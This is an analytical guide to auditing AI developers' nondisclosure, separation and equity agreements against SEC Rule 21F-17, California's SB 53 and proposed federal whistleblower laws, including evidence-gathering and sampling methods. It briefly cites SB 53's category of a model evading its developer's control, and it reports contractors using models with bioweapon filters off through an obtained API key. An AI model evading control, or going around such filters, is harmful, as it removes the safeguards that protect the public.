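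Besides challenging the agreements' wording, the complaint asked for an investigation of the underlying misconduct that the agreements may have intimidated employees into not disclosing, according to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024). The July letter asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, notify past and current employees of their rights, and pay a fine for all the improper agreements.

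Kohn said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation, according to its article *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. An SEC representative declined to confirm that a submission existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). A web search found no published outcome. The SEC may have closed the matter quietly or never opened a case, so the lack of a published outcome does not show that OpenAI's agreements complied with the rule.

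The complaint also reached Congress. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many had received it. An auditor can ask any company with a consent clause the same questions about permission requests. An absence of requests would be hard to interpret, because employees who want to report their employer are unlikely to ask it for permission.

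### When the rule covers a safety concern

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, but most safety concerns are not about securities. For example, an engineer may believe that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the company has been honest with its investors about that danger, the engineer probably has nothing to report to the SEC.

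The concern may qualify if the company has misled investors. For example, the company that Bullock and Arnold imagine, with its easily bypassed safeguards, might tell investors in a funding round that those safeguards block cyberattacks. If the truth would matter to a reasonable investor, an engineer there may know of a possible securities violation. This can happen at a private company too, because securities fraud law covers sales of private shares.

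The rule covers reports of "possible" violations, so the engineer does not have to prove one first. But someone who tests models may never have seen what the company told investors, and may not realise that a false safety claim could interest a securities regulator. The rule also does not cover conversations with journalists, outside evaluators or public safety agencies.

The limit restricts what a person may safely report much more than it restricts which clauses an auditor can object to. An award waiver in a safety researcher's separation agreement is a defect even if the researcher knows nothing about the company's finances, because the clause would apply to any securities violation they did know about. Monolith's and Foot Locker's waivers violated the rule even though the SEC did not identify anything that the signers had wanted to report.

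### A checklist of defects

The following questions apply to each document. If the answer to any of the first six is yes, the document contains wording that the SEC has treated as a violation in at least one settlement. A yes to the seventh is a weaker finding, because that question comes from Davis Polk's advice to companies and from the OpenAI complaint.

1. Does the person need anyone's approval before contacting an agency?
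2. Does the person have to tell the company about a report, or about an agency's request for information?
3. Does the agreement allow disclosure only when a law or court order requires it, or only in answer to an agency's questions?
4. Does the person give up an award, "monetary relief" or "individual relief" from a government proceeding, with no exception for whistleblower awards?
5. Does the person declare that they have made no complaint to any agency, or promise not to make one, with no exception for protected reports?
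6. Does a duty to keep a settlement and its underlying facts secret lack an exception for voluntary reports to the SEC?
7. Does a nondisparagement or cooperation clause lack its own exception for reports to agencies?

The auditor should look beyond employment contracts, since KBR's form was a one-page promise attached to an investigations manual. Davis Polk also recommends checking consulting agreements with particular care, because the lawyers who review them often do not handle employment agreements and may not know the rule. Old agreements matter too, since Littler, an employment law firm, reports that the SEC has asked companies for every confidentiality, settlement and severance agreement made with employees since 2010.

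OpenAI's General Release fails the fourth question outright. The sixth and seventh require a closer reading of the release, because the answers depend on whether the exception for agency charges also applies to the duty of secrecy and the ban on disparagement. None of the questions covers the seven-day deadline or the threat to vested equity. The auditor needs other criteria for those terms, and for safety reports unrelated to investors.

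## California's SB 53 and other laws that protect safety reports

Rule 21F-17 does little to help an engineer whose company has been honest with investors about a dangerous model. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, may help that engineer because it protects some reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. The full text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw also publishes, contains the terms that matter most to a contract review.

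### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold without starting a new model. The law classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

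LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large developer. That list is almost certainly out of date. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has billions of dollars in revenue, which probably makes xAI a large developer too. Google and Anthropic easily pass the revenue test, and the models they released during 2026 very probably pass the compute test.

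Companies seldom publish their compute totals, so an outsider can't be sure whether a company meets SB 53's thresholds. The auditor should ask for the total compute used to train the company's largest model, including later training, and for the whole corporate group's revenue in the previous year. A published safety framework suggests that a company is a large developer, since SB 53 requires one only from large developers, but it isn't proof because the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

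LawAI points out that the Labor Code applies only to employment contracts governed by California law. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't protect the DeepMind staff in London who objected to their nondisparagement clause.

### Danger for some employees, lawbreaking for all

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk even if the company has not broken the law. All other employees depend on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

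A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
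- evade the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however large it is.

The threshold of 50 applies to the size of the possible harm rather than the expected number of deaths. Suppose an engineer sees a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill 400 people. The expected number of deaths is 20, but the possible incident is far above the threshold. Whether a 5% chance is "material" is a separate question, and the law does not set a minimum probability.

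It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI notes that the term could include anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code treats theft of model weights that causes property loss as a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The auditor usually doesn't have to settle this to judge a template, because companies tend to give safety engineers the same confidentiality agreement as everyone else.

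Section 1102.5 existed long before SB 53, but SB 53 made it more useful by creating new legal duties whose violation employees can report. Frontier developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks.

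This could change the outcome for Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which publicly misstates the results of its cyberattack tests. If SB 53 covered that company, the misstatement might well be illegal, and any of its California employees could report it to the authorities. However, SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

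### Section 1107.1 as audit criteria

Subsection (a) contains the main ban. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53's transparency duties, and it may not retaliate against the employee for the disclosure. The ban protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

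Two of these are less clear than they look. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's seems more likely, because subsection (c) lets covered employees use a hotline run by the state's Attorney General, and SB 53 requires the Attorney General to send the state Legislature a yearly summary of employees' reports, starting in 2027. It is harder to tell whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", a doubt that both Luskin and LawAI raise. A careful drafter would avoid the question by naming Congress in the carve-out.

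A carve-out fails this criterion if it mentions only the SEC or if, like the one in Orrick's offer letter template, it covers only violations of law.

A company might not breach SB 53 by leaving an old agreement in place. If an engineer signed a confidentiality agreement with no carve-out in 2023, for example, the company entered into it before the law took effect and may never try to enforce it, and subsection (a) doesn't forbid a company to "maintain" a contract. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, so it is also unclear how far SB 53 protects someone who has signed a separation agreement and left. The auditor should record both kinds of agreement as deterrent and describe their legal status as uncertain.

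Subsection (b) forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. According to the California Legislature's summary, the older law bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents such reports and does not mention contracts. SB 53 added contracts, but only for covered employees. A company that puts the same restrictive clause in everyone's contract has arguably adopted a policy, so the older ban may apply anyway.

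Subsection (d) requires clear notice to covered employees of their rights and responsibilities, and describes two ways to give it. The company can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent one, and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges the notice. The second method is easier to audit, because the auditor can compare the acknowledgements with a list of covered employees, which the company presumably needs anyway to know whom to notify.

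Subsection (e) applies only to large frontier developers, which must provide a "reasonable" internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. It therefore needs a way to reply to someone it cannot identify, which an ordinary suggestion box does not provide.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This duty does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. But SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from showing that person the report, so the auditor should check whether the company's own procedure does.

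LawAI finds two other weaknesses in the channel. Good faith is enough to use it, but SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief, a stricter test. The law also doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who made a report, which could be easy if only a small group may use the channel.

Subsection (g) sets the burden of proof in a lawsuit. Suppose an engineer reports a risk in March and the company dismisses them in April for missing deadlines. The engineer must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A written warning about deadlines from January would help the company. The auditor checks the contracts for any term that could undercut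 this rule, such as the one giving SpaceX sole discretion over what counts as cause.

### Whether a frightening clause "prevents" a report

SB 53's "prevents" is narrower than the SEC rule's "impede", so a clause that only makes a report expensive or risky may not breach SB 53.

There is a decent case for reading "prevents" broadly. SB 53 bans making a restrictive contract as well as enforcing one, so a clause can breach it without being enforced. If "prevents" covered only clauses that a court would uphold, the ban would achieve almost nothing, because a clause that conflicts with the statute is presumably unenforceable. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally. Gantt reads the word "contract" as stopping companies from defeating the law with broad nondisclosure or nondisparagement agreements.

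The ordinary meaning of "prevent" points the other way, because an employee who is afraid to report can still report. SB 53 mentions a "chilling effect" on other employees only as something a court must consider before granting a temporary order, and the Legislature could have put it in the ban itself. But the choice of verb deserves only limited weight, since the drafters seem to have borrowed it from section 1102.5 and may never have considered "impede".

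The narrower reading seems more likely to be correct for clauses that deter employees from reporting without forbidding it, though courts have had less than a year to interpret the statute. A clause whose wording forbids a report probably violates SB 53, even if the company could never enforce it. The table applies both tests to some common wordings, assuming that the contract has no carve-out and that a covered employee signed it in 2026.

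| Wording | Does it "prevent" a report under SB 53? | Does it "impede" a report to the SEC? |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure of non-public information to anyone | Very probably, because it forbids the report | Very probably |
| Company consent before contacting an agency | Probably, until the company consents | Yes, as in KBR's case |
| Notice to the company before contacting an agency | Doubtful, because the employee can give notice and then report | Yes, in the SEC's view |
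| Award waiver | Probably not | Yes, in the SEC's view |
| Power to cancel vested shares for "any breach of duty" | Doubtful, unless another clause makes the report a breach | Arguably |

SB 53 separately bans retaliation, so the "prevents" question matters much less if the company cancels someone's shares because they reported a danger. But the ban only helps people who have already reported. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

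### Five test cases

Suppose a safety engineer in California, whose job is to test models for biological risks, finds that a model gives expert-level help with releasing a pathogen and estimates that one attack could kill 60 people. If the engineer reports this to the Attorney General, SB 53 very probably protects them, and no contract may prevent the report. Luskin worries that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, which is more than a good-faith belief. LawAI considers the standard of "reasonable cause to believe" friendly to whistleblowers. LawAI's reading fits the text better, because the engineer needs good grounds for the belief, not proof of the risk. Still, both expect the high threshold to discourage people from reporting.

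If the same engineer estimates 40 deaths, the report falls below the threshold. The engineer might still qualify by counting injuries, since SB 53 adds deaths and serious injuries together, and 40 deaths with 11 serious injuries make 51. They could also report a violation instead, for example if the company skipped a test it committed to in its published framework. Otherwise, a contract that bars the report does not seem to breach section 1107.1. This is odd, because the engineer has to estimate a death toll before they can tell whether their confidentiality agreement allows them to speak.

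A recruiter at the same company is almost certainly not a covered employee under SB 53. Suppose a departing researcher tells the recruiter that the company has stopped following its safety framework. Section 1102.5 protects the recruiter who reports this to a government agency if the recruiter's belief is reasonable, but that may be harder to show with second-hand information. If the researcher had described a dangerous model but no violation, neither law would protect the recruiter's report.

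Both statutes cover only employees, so a contractor might do the same testing as the engineer and have no protection. This is a serious gap, since AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluations. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

Finally, the engineer might tell a journalist about the risk of 60 deaths. SB 53 does not include the public or the press among the recipients of protected reports, and it makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger, so a confidentiality clause that forbids the conversation is probably lawful under SB 53.

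### The $10,000 penalty

Section 1107.1 sets no fine of its own, but the state's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation under the existing Labor Code, according to LawAI. By comparison, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's transparency duties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, a $10,000 fine is 0.002% of revenue.

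LawAI calls the penalty meagre but says a whistleblower's lawsuit could deter companies more, since the employee could win damages and a court order. Luskin is less confident, because SB 53 doesn't specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which invites litigation over what an employee can recover. The law does let a court award legal fees to a successful plaintiff, and it preserves remedies under other state laws. Luskin also notes that California already allows claims for dismissals that violate public policy.

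These remedies mostly help people who have suffered retaliation. An employee who reads a contract and stays silent usually has no dismissal to sue over. A temporary court order might help such an employee more, because a covered employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee could perhaps use one to challenge a clause before the company enforces it.

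Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, consider state penalties wholly insufficient for companies this rich. They propose a fine in the federal bill of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

### New York's wider standard

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. It also covers independent contractors. Under this standard, the risk of 40 deaths in the engineer's case would probably qualify, and the contractor's report might too.

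New York's law addresses retaliation but, unlike SB 53, does not ban restrictive contracts. An auditor whose company has staff in both states should therefore test the wording against SB 53 but make the carve-out wide enough to cover the reports New York protects. A carve-out for "any danger to public health or safety" would do this, and engineers in California would not have to estimate deaths before reporting a danger.

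### Federal proposals

Three federal proposals would go further, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

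By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether either version contains the whistleblower amendment, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

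The Grassley bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal a model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The bill expressly includes members of Congress among the permitted recipients. The engineer whose concern was a risk of 40 deaths and the contractor would both have a good claim to protection, but the engineer who went to a journalist probably would not.

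The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June. Its whistleblower section also covers contractors and former employees. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law only, but it also protects the disclosures that federal civil servants may make, including reports of substantial and specific dangers. Courts would have to decide how rules for civil servants apply to a private company.

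The draft could also weaken California's protections. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still enforce laws of general applicability. Section 1102.5 is a general law, so it should remain enforceable. SB 53's duties on testing and safety frameworks look much more likely to be blocked, and section 1107.1 might or might not be. If those duties were blocked, employees would have fewer state-law violations to report under section 1102.5, though the draft's federal transparency duties might replace some of the lost state duties.

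When the senators introduced the Grassley bill, Senator Chris Coons's office named restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the problem (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill only partly solves it. Gitau and colleagues explain that it would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but would not ban the company from writing one. They propose a ban, modelled on the SEC rule, on "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" any agreement that employees could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. This would cover both unenforceable clauses that still deter employees and old contracts that SB 53 may miss.

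Critics name other gaps too:

- The bill leaves out evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay, and those who work for a separate testing organisation.
- It doesn't expressly treat the loss of equity as retaliation, and courts disagree about whether unvested equity is recoverable.
- It doesn't cover violations of state law, so it would not protect someone for reporting a breach of SB 53.
- The words "failure to appropriately respond" could let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

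Sayidali and colleagues still consider the Grassley bill the strongest of the proposals, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass it. An auditor can use the proposed ban as a test of good practice, as long as the audit report labels it as a proposal and keeps it separate from the legal criteria.

### Criteria and evidence

The criteria below come from SB 53 and section 1102.5, except where the table marks them as good practice.

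| Criterion | Whom it binds | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows whether it is a frontier developer, and whether it is large | Any company that may be near the thresholds (good practice) | Compute records for the largest model; group accounts for the previous year |
| No contract or policy prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's transparency duties to the four recipients | Every frontier developer | Every version of each contract template used since 1 January 2026; current policies |
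| The carve-out covers dangers that break no law | Every frontier developer | The carve-out itself, read with any later sentence that limits it |
| No contract prevents a covered employee from reporting a violation of law | Every frontier developer | Confidentiality, equity and separation agreements |
| No policy prevents any employee from reporting a violation of law | Every California employer | Employee handbook, code of conduct and confidentiality policy |
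| The company does not enforce restrictive terms in older contracts against protected reports | Every frontier developer | Warning letters to staff and the legal department's record of claims |
| The company has decided who its covered employees are | Every frontier developer (good practice) | A list of names and job titles, with the reasoning |
| Covered employees receive notice of their rights | Every frontier developer | Dated photographs of posted notices, with the notices sent to new and remote staff; or yearly acknowledgements matched to the list |
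| Covered employees can report anonymously | Large frontier developers | The written procedure and the record of a test report |
| The person who reported gets an update every month | Large frontier developers | Dated messages in the case log |
| Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter | Large frontier developers | Board papers and the list of people who received them |
| An accused officer or director does not see the report | Large frontier developers (good practice) | The written procedure and the distribution list for that case |
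| No term tries to reverse the burden of proof | Every frontier developer | Definitions of "cause" in equity plans; dispute terms in employment and separation agreements |

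## Assembling the full set of documents

Several of the SB 53 criteria require the auditor to see every version of a contract, but the auditor can't tell from the contracts received whether any are missing. The legal department usually supplies them, and it may not know that a foreign office still uses an old form. Before reading the contracts, the auditor therefore uses records kept outside the legal department to list who should have signed which agreements, then compares the list with the documents received.

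The auditor should request all the documents before starting to read them. If the auditor asks for more only after finding a bad clause, the company will already know which documents it might want to withhold.

The auditor also has to decide which companies in the group the audit covers and how far back it goes. A five-year limit is practical, but it leaves out people who signed older agreements that bind them for life, so the audit report has to state the limit.

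### Where the documents are

The SEC examination office's 2016 risk alert provides a reasonable first list: compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements. WilmerHale described the alert at the time as the agency's most comprehensive guidance on what it expected of companies under the whistleblower rules. An auditor of an AI developer has to add at least the equity documents.

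Regulatory and Compliance, a blog by lawyers at Proskauer, adds nondisclosure agreements, releases and training materials to the set. It describes a company that the SEC alleged had committed a violation. The company's code of conduct let employees report possible violations to the government, but its compliance manual and training forbade them to contact a regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. An auditor who had collected only the code of conduct would have missed this restriction.

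| Source | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | Signed offer letters, confidentiality agreements and separation agreements | The obvious place to look, but files often go missing when a company changes software |
| E-signature logs | Every document sent for signature, including those that expired or that the recipient declined | Shows offers that nobody signed, and how long people had to decide |
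| Equity administrator's records | All awards, transfers and cancellations, with the plan and agreement behind each | An outside firm often keeps them |
| Payroll leaver lists | Employing company, start and leaving dates, final payments | Usually the most complete list of people |
| Outside counsel's templates | Final forms supplied to the company, and agreements negotiated for individuals | Senior departures may bypass the personnel department |
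| Contractor and staffing-agency contracts | The developer's terms with the agency, and the agency's terms with the worker | The worker may have signed nothing with the developer itself |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Local contracts and handbooks, in the original language | Local lawyers may have rewritten or dropped a carve-out |
| Acquired companies | Contracts and equity plans that the developer took over | Old promises may still bind people who never signed the developer's forms |
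| Information-handling policies | Current and past versions, with dates | Can define "confidential" more widely than the contract does |
| Onboarding slides | Slides, speaker notes and recordings | New staff may remember these better than the contract |

Companies can easily leave out the contracts of agency workers, who may also see safety problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Other workers at a vendor are well placed to notice this kind of misuse, but the agreement that governs whether they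 may report it is probably in the vendor's files.

### Matching the lists

The worked examples from here on use an invented developer with 3,000 current staff. Over the last five years, 900 people have left, and its legal department says it has used 36 template versions. A template version is one dated wording of a standard form.

The auditor starts with payroll records, because an employee or the tax authority will soon notice if someone is missing from them. Ideally, the auditor gets the list directly from the payroll provider. To check that it is complete, the auditor adds the number of people hired to the starting headcount, subtracts the number who left, and compares the result with the current headcount. The invented developer had 700 staff five years ago and has since hired 3,200 people and lost 900, so it should have 3,000 now, which matches its actual headcount. If it had only 2,960,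 the list of leavers would be about 40 names short.

Next, the auditor looks for a separation agreement for each former employee and groups the employees by what the search finds. A refusal to sign counts as a record, and so does a note that the company offered no agreement. The auditor should check some of those notes against the e-signature log, which would show an offer that expired unsigned. At OpenAI, such a log would probably have shown the seven-day deadline without anyone opening the release.

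The first request turns up no record for 60 of the hypothetical developer's former employees. A second search finds 21 signed agreements in an e-signature account that only the London subsidiary uses, and 12 more at an outside law firm that had negotiated them individually.

| Invented developer's leavers | After the first request | After the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a separation agreement | 640 | 673 |
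| Refused to sign | 70 | 70 |
| Received no offer, according to a dated note | 130 | 130 |
| No record | 60 | 27 |
| Total | 900 | 900 |

The auditor then matches equity holders to the grant agreements on file. If a holder has no grant agreement, a document is probably missing. If someone has a grant agreement but no longer holds equity, they may have sold it, let options lapse or had it cancelled, so the auditor asks for a record of the transaction that reduced the holding to zero. At the invented developer, 12 holders have no grant agreement. All of them came from a start-up that the developer bought three years ago. Nobody had mentioned the start-up's equity plan or confidentiality agreement, so the auditor adds both to the set.

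The last step is to match the signed texts to the template versions. Software strips out names, dates and amounts, then compares what remains with each template. The match has to be exact, because deleting one sentence can remove a carve-out while leaving 99% of the text the same. Scanned copies produce false differences where the software misreads a letter, so a person has to check the mismatches.

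Of the invented developer's 673 signed separation agreements, 610 match a version on the legal department's list. Another 44 use four wordings that are not on the list, which raises the total number of template versions from 36 to 40. The remaining 19 are one-off texts. A review of only the listed templates would miss the wording of these 63 unlisted agreements. The same comparison for offer letters, confidentiality agreements and equity awards finds no further versions.

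### The 27 leavers without a file

The gap may be harmless. The company may have offered these 27 people nothing and not recorded that, or it may have lost their papers. But some may have signed confidential settlements that only a law firm holds, or someone may have withheld the files.

Payroll records can help separate these explanations. If a leaver received a lump sum that was not wages, holiday pay or a bonus, an agreement very likely exists. The auditor can also ask leavers during the interviews described in a later section.

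The auditor should check whose files are missing, as well as how many. Suppose that 45 of the invented developer's 900 leavers, or 5%, worked on safety. If files went missing at random, one or two of the 27 missing files would belong to safety staff. If nine do, chance is a very poor explanation, because random loss would produce nine or more less than once in 100,000 times. The cause could still be innocent, such as a safety team that belonged to the acquired start-up, but the company would need to show this.

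Even if the missing files never turn up, the auditor can report how much they could matter. If none of the 673 signed agreements contains a lifelong nondisparagement clause, the auditor can say that at most 27 of the people who left in those five years made such a promise in a separation agreement, but not that nobody did. That number is small for the company as a whole, but it would be large if most of the 27 had tested the company's models for danger.

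The gap also limits any later repair, because a company can't send corrections to signers it doesn't know it has.

### Checking against published agreements

All the records so far come from the company or from firms it pays. Public filings provide a partial outside check. Companies with shares listed in the United States, and those preparing to list, generally must file their executives' employment contracts and main equity plans with the SEC as exhibits, which anyone can read once the filing is public.

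The auditor checks that the documents the company supplied include each one it has publicly filed. SpaceX's equity plan is public, for example, so an auditor of its AI business would expect to receive the same text, along with the award agreements that staff sign under it. If the plan is missing or differs from the published copy, the auditor has good reason to doubt the rest of the set. Leaked documents can also be used to check the set. Vox published three versions of OpenAI's exit papers, and an auditor of that company should be able to find all three among the documents supplied.

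Checking the set against the company's filed exhibits can reveal missing documents but can't confirm that the set is complete. Exhibits mostly concern executives and equity, and a company seldom has to file the confidentiality agreement that an ordinary engineer signs, so a set that contains every exhibit may still lack the documents that matter most. A private developer with no plans to go public may have filed nothing.

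### Privilege and privacy

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, and a company may cite it to refuse a request. It rarely justifies withholding a signed agreement or a blank template that the company sends to staff, since employees have already seen these documents. The company can reasonably refuse to share emails in which a lawyer explains why a clause is there, because showing them to an auditor could forfeit the privilege. The auditor should ask instead for a log of the date, author and type of each withheld document. The auditor can usually establish what a clause says and who signed it, but not why a lawyer added it.

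Personnel files also contain medical notes, visa papers and disciplinary records, none of which the auditor needs. For staff in the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law requires the company to share no more personal data than is necessary for the audit. The company can give each person a code and use it in the payroll, equity and e-signature records, so that the auditor can match the lists without names. Someone, preferably an outside firm, must keep the key that links codes to names, because the auditor will need to trace a few codes back to real people to check that the company has not invented anyone or left anyone out.

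Published counts can identify people too. If an audit report states that one member of a four-person team refused to sign, that person's former colleagues will probably know who it was.

### Whether evaluators can already see these documents

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work on their premises, but the evaluators' access does not appear to extend to reviewing employment terms.

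Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. 春夏冬 (2026) summarises its terms in Japanese in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The six METR staff can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The examples of excluded material are customer data, privileged information and model architecture. Employment documents are not among these examples, but a risk assessment team would not normally have its colleagues' contracts.

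OpenAI gives its outside assessors narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what they may receive as needed, which ranges from model checkpoints and source code to discussions with researchers. The list includes no employment documents, and none of the four assessments is about employment terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot's access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

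Even that promise would not have been enough for this purpose, because an ordinary employee can read the company's policies and their own contract, but not the separation agreements of 900 former employees. An auditor of employment terms needs a separate agreement that lists the records in the source table.

### The auditor's right to publish

The auditor's contract determines how much of the audit others will see. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest can publish only with its approval. METR's embedded team is in the highest tier. Anthropic cannot veto that team's reports, but it can require the team to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

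Redactions can remove important evidence from a document. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report because the information could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

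Protecting information from competitors is a much weaker reason to redact employment contracts, because the wording of a nondisparagement clause could not help a competitor the way details of model training could. A general right to redact "non-public information" would still let the company withhold both, and OpenAI's 2024 release expressly counted "contract provisions" as proprietary. Before starting, the auditor should therefore secure an explicit right to quote template wording and to publish the number of people each version binds.

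What employees say is harder to protect. Under Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, the team cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. In a contract audit, the same restriction on publishing would let the company block publication of an employee's account of pressure to sign, unless the auditor could confirm it from a source such as the e-signature log.

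Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes some terms worth copying. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if the public version has redactions. For the invented developer, the equivalent would be a published table of the records requested and received, including the 27 missing files, and an unredacted copy for the board.

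The auditor should also review their own contract using the same checklist. It may require them to get the company's consent before contacting an agency, which is the kind of clause the audit is meant to find.

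## Choosing which agreements to read

After assembling the documents, the auditor should read every template version before opening any individual's file. Companies make most of their agreements from templates, so if a lawyer omits a carve-out from one version, every agreement made from that version will have the same defect, though the next version may be sound.

For the invented developer, this means reading all 40 versions, plus the 19 one-off separation agreements that match none of them. Together these texts contain the wording of all 673 signed separation agreements. A random sample of signed copies would be a poor substitute. The four wordings missing from the legal department's list have 11 signers each on average. A random sample of 60 signed separation agreements would miss a wording with 11 signers about 36% of the time, and many of the 60 would repeat a text the auditor had already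 read.

Individual files can still differ from the template. The matching software ignores dates and amounts, so it doesn't distinguish an agreement that allows seven days to sign from one that allows 21. It also ignores side letters, which can add a promise of silence to an otherwise harmless agreement. The auditor has to read individual files to find these differences, and the files of the 900 employees who left the developer are a sensible place to start.

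The auditor should pick names from the payroll list and then ask for those employees' files. If the company supplies a stack of files to choose from, the auditor can't select any that the company has left out. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of listed US companies, likewise advises auditors looking for unrecorded debts to select from a source that includes the omitted items.

### The chance of missing every defect

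Suppose there are N files, of which D are defective, and the auditor reads n of them at random. The chance of missing every defect is:

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction is the number of samples the auditor could draw, and the top is the number of those that contain no defective files. For example, an auditor who reads three files out of 10 can draw 120 samples. If two of the 10 files are defective, 56 of those samples miss both, so the chance of missing both is 56/120, or about 47%.

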